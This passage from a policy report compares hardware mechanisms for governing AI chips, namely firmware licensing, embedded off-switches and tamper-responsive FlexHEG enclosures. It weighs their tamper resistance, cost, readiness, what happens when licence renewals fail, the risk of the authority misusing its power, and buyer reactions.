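The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that opening it leaves a trace, as with an inspector's seal, or tamper-responsive, so that opening it triggers a reaction. A tamper-responsive enclosure might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if it breaks. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break, the system erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip, for example by setting fuses throughout it. Dalrymple wants a chip under physical attack to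 "fail bricked", that is, become useless.

A tamper-responsive enclosure could therefore protect a fully dormant feature. An owner who opened it to cut a throttle's control line would ruin the chip, even if the chip had never needed a licence. Firmware licensing and embedded off-switches offer no comparable protection under permission by default. But the enclosure would not stop an attack through a firmware flaw, so the regulator would still need attestation and rollback protection.

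Cooling and repairs are major practical problems. Some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Larger enclosures are easier to fit around existing equipment, but they are more likely to contain a chip that needs repair. If 5% of chips failed each year, 81% of eight-chip enclosures would have at least one failure within four years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure after every failure.

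False alarms could also be expensive. If the tamper response wrongly destroyed 0.1% of an owner's 10,000 chips each year, the owner would lose about $360,000 a year. A hacker who could trigger the response remotely could do far more damage, so Petrie and colleagues would keep it separate from the guarantee processor and unreachable from outside.

### What anyone has built or tested

Nobody is publicly known to have built an AI chip with embedded off-switches or a complete FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a FlexHEG prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

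The best evidence about throttles comes from a simulation of an Nvidia A100 running AI models, in which Ma, Forzani and colleagues restricted parts of the chip's memory system (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, 2026). Cutting the capacity of a shared on-chip memory to one-eighth reduced performance by 80% while the model processed a prompt, but had almost no effect while it generated an answer. Making the same memory eight times slower did roughly the reverse, mainly reducing performance while the model generated an answer. A throttle meant to slow both stages would therefore need more than one restriction.

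The restrictions took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 50 microseconds at 1.5 billion cycles per second, and needed fewer than about 10,000 extra storage elements. This is encouraging evidence that a throttle could be small and fast. But the simulation did not test resistance to tampering, because Ma and colleagues assumed that attackers could not alter the chip's hardware. An 80% reduction would leave 10,000 chips with the computing power of 2,000 unrestricted chips, compared with 100 under RAND's proposed 1% limit.

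Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under a US government security standard, and knew of no public report of one being broken. They still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what this would cost per device. The processors in these enclosures also produce much less heat than AI chips.

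Others are adapting this protection to AI hardware. Speakers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a self-destruct mechanism for GPUs that they had developed with commercially available products. TamperSec, a company that jonathan h advertised jobs for on the forum LessWrong, is developing enclosures meant to stop attackers from disabling governance mechanisms on AI chips.

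A FlexHEG would also need encrypted links between chips for work spread across many processors, and these are further along in development. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs.

### How the designs compare

| | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Weak against physical attacks | An owner must defeat thousands of blocks | Opening the enclosure can destroy the chip |
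| Single points of failure | Start-up process, firmware and signing keys | Signing keys and flaws shared by all blocks | Guarantee processor, enclosure and signing keys |
| Repairs | Little change | Servers are repairable, but blocks inside a chip are not | Difficult once the enclosure is closed |
| Added cost | Mostly software and administration | About 0.5% of transistors, plus design work | Enclosure, processor and encryption |
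| Chips already sold | Possible through an update | Not possible | Partly possible |
| Readiness | Perhaps a year | Years, with no known prototype | Years, with an early prototype |

Petrie estimated that developers could build a basic version of firmware licensing in three months and a more robust one in six. The same licences could later work with more secure hardware, so a government could start with firmware and move to that hardware without replacing the whole licensing system.

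Petrie and Aarne think a major outside project costing $10–100 million could lead to FlexHEG deployment in two to four years if integration proved straightforward. If manufacturers built FlexHEGs into new chips instead, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but an outside project starting in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2031.

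They guess that developers might tolerate a 1–2% increase in data-centre costs in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it. These are limits on what developers would accept, and the actual cost could be higher. Encrypting all traffic over Nvidia's fast links between GPUs could alone take about 3% of an H100's computing power if the chip had no dedicated encryption hardware.

A separate guarantee processor is easier to add to existing equipment than new circuitry, but somebody could steal the chips before a factory fitted it. If each chip worked only with its own guarantee processor, chips stolen this way would not work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that full FlexHEGs will appear mainly in new chips, so older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees.

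Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. That seems sensible, but an enclosure would concentrate the risk in one processor. Embedded off-switches would help if somebody got past the enclosure, and a manufacturer could in principle use both.

### What happens if renewals fail?

If chips were restricted by default, a broken licensing service could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. At $3 per chip-hour, an outage affecting 10,000 chips would cost about $30,000 an hour in lost computing alone. A hospital that depended on those chips might suffer much greater harm.

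Longer licences reduce this risk but delay enforcement. If chips had 30-day licences and renewed them after 15 days, the owner would have 15 days to fix a problem, but the regulator might wait 30 days for every chip to stop. With two-day licences renewed after one day, the owner would have one day and the regulator might wait two.

In the embedded off-switch design, a power failure would reset every block's allowance to zero, so longer licences would not help. A site with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would then need 10 million new licences. A service issuing 23,000 per second would take just over seven minutes to supply them if it had no other requests. A local backup service could restart the site if the site's connection also failed, but the regulator would have to protect another set of signing keys.

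Unlicensed chips could also be designed to slow down or keep running only in small groups, instead of stopping. The regulator would have to accept that smugglers could use their chips in the same limited way.

### Could the authority misuse its power?

Restriction by default gives the authority more power than a dormant off-switch does, because the authority can stop chips by doing nothing. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing "would have significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several governments to approve new rules or licences.

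Requiring several governments to sign protects chip owners from new restrictions but makes licence renewals easier to block. Suppose seven governments hold keys, and five must sign any new restriction or renewal. No group of four could impose a restriction, but any three could stop chips by refusing to renew their licences. If one signature were enough for renewal, no government alone could stop the chips, but any government could keep a smuggler's chips running. A reasonable compromise might be to require many signatures for stricter rules and fewer for routine renewals.

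A permanent set of allowed uses, such as work on small clusters, would limit the damage from misuse. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that the authority could not fix a flaw in those rules without the users' cooperation. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future restrictions, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. Until that is possible, owners would have to rely partly on law and politics, which may not satisfy Nvidia or foreign buyers.

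### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Some buyers would probably prefer chips that do not need a foreign government's permission to run. They could keep older chips longer or buy from a manufacturer that does not require licences. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival country's own chip development. Mandatory licensing could have a similar effect.

The pressure to switch would be weaker if all the leading manufacturers had the same requirement, or if alternatives were much slower. Governments could also offer something in return. Petrie suggests that licensing could let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. This would appeal less to customers who can already buy unrestricted chips.

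### Is a feature that always runs still dormant?

A licensing system that runs from the day of sale already collects reports and can stop a chip, so it is not strictly dormant. Calling it dormant could mislead buyers about what they were accepting. Such a system also lacks part of the appeal of dormancy, which was that governments could install a feature before agreeing to use it. They would have to agree, before the chips were sold, at least on who issued licences and what happened when one expired.

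The system could still place very light demands on owners at first. The regulator could approve every request, issue long licences, and collect no information about what the chips were computing. The law could require a separate decision before the regulator could refuse a licence for any reason other than theft or smuggling. If buyers would not accept even that, a tamper-responsive enclosure around an idle throttle would be closer to true dormancy, because only the tamper sensors would have to stay on.
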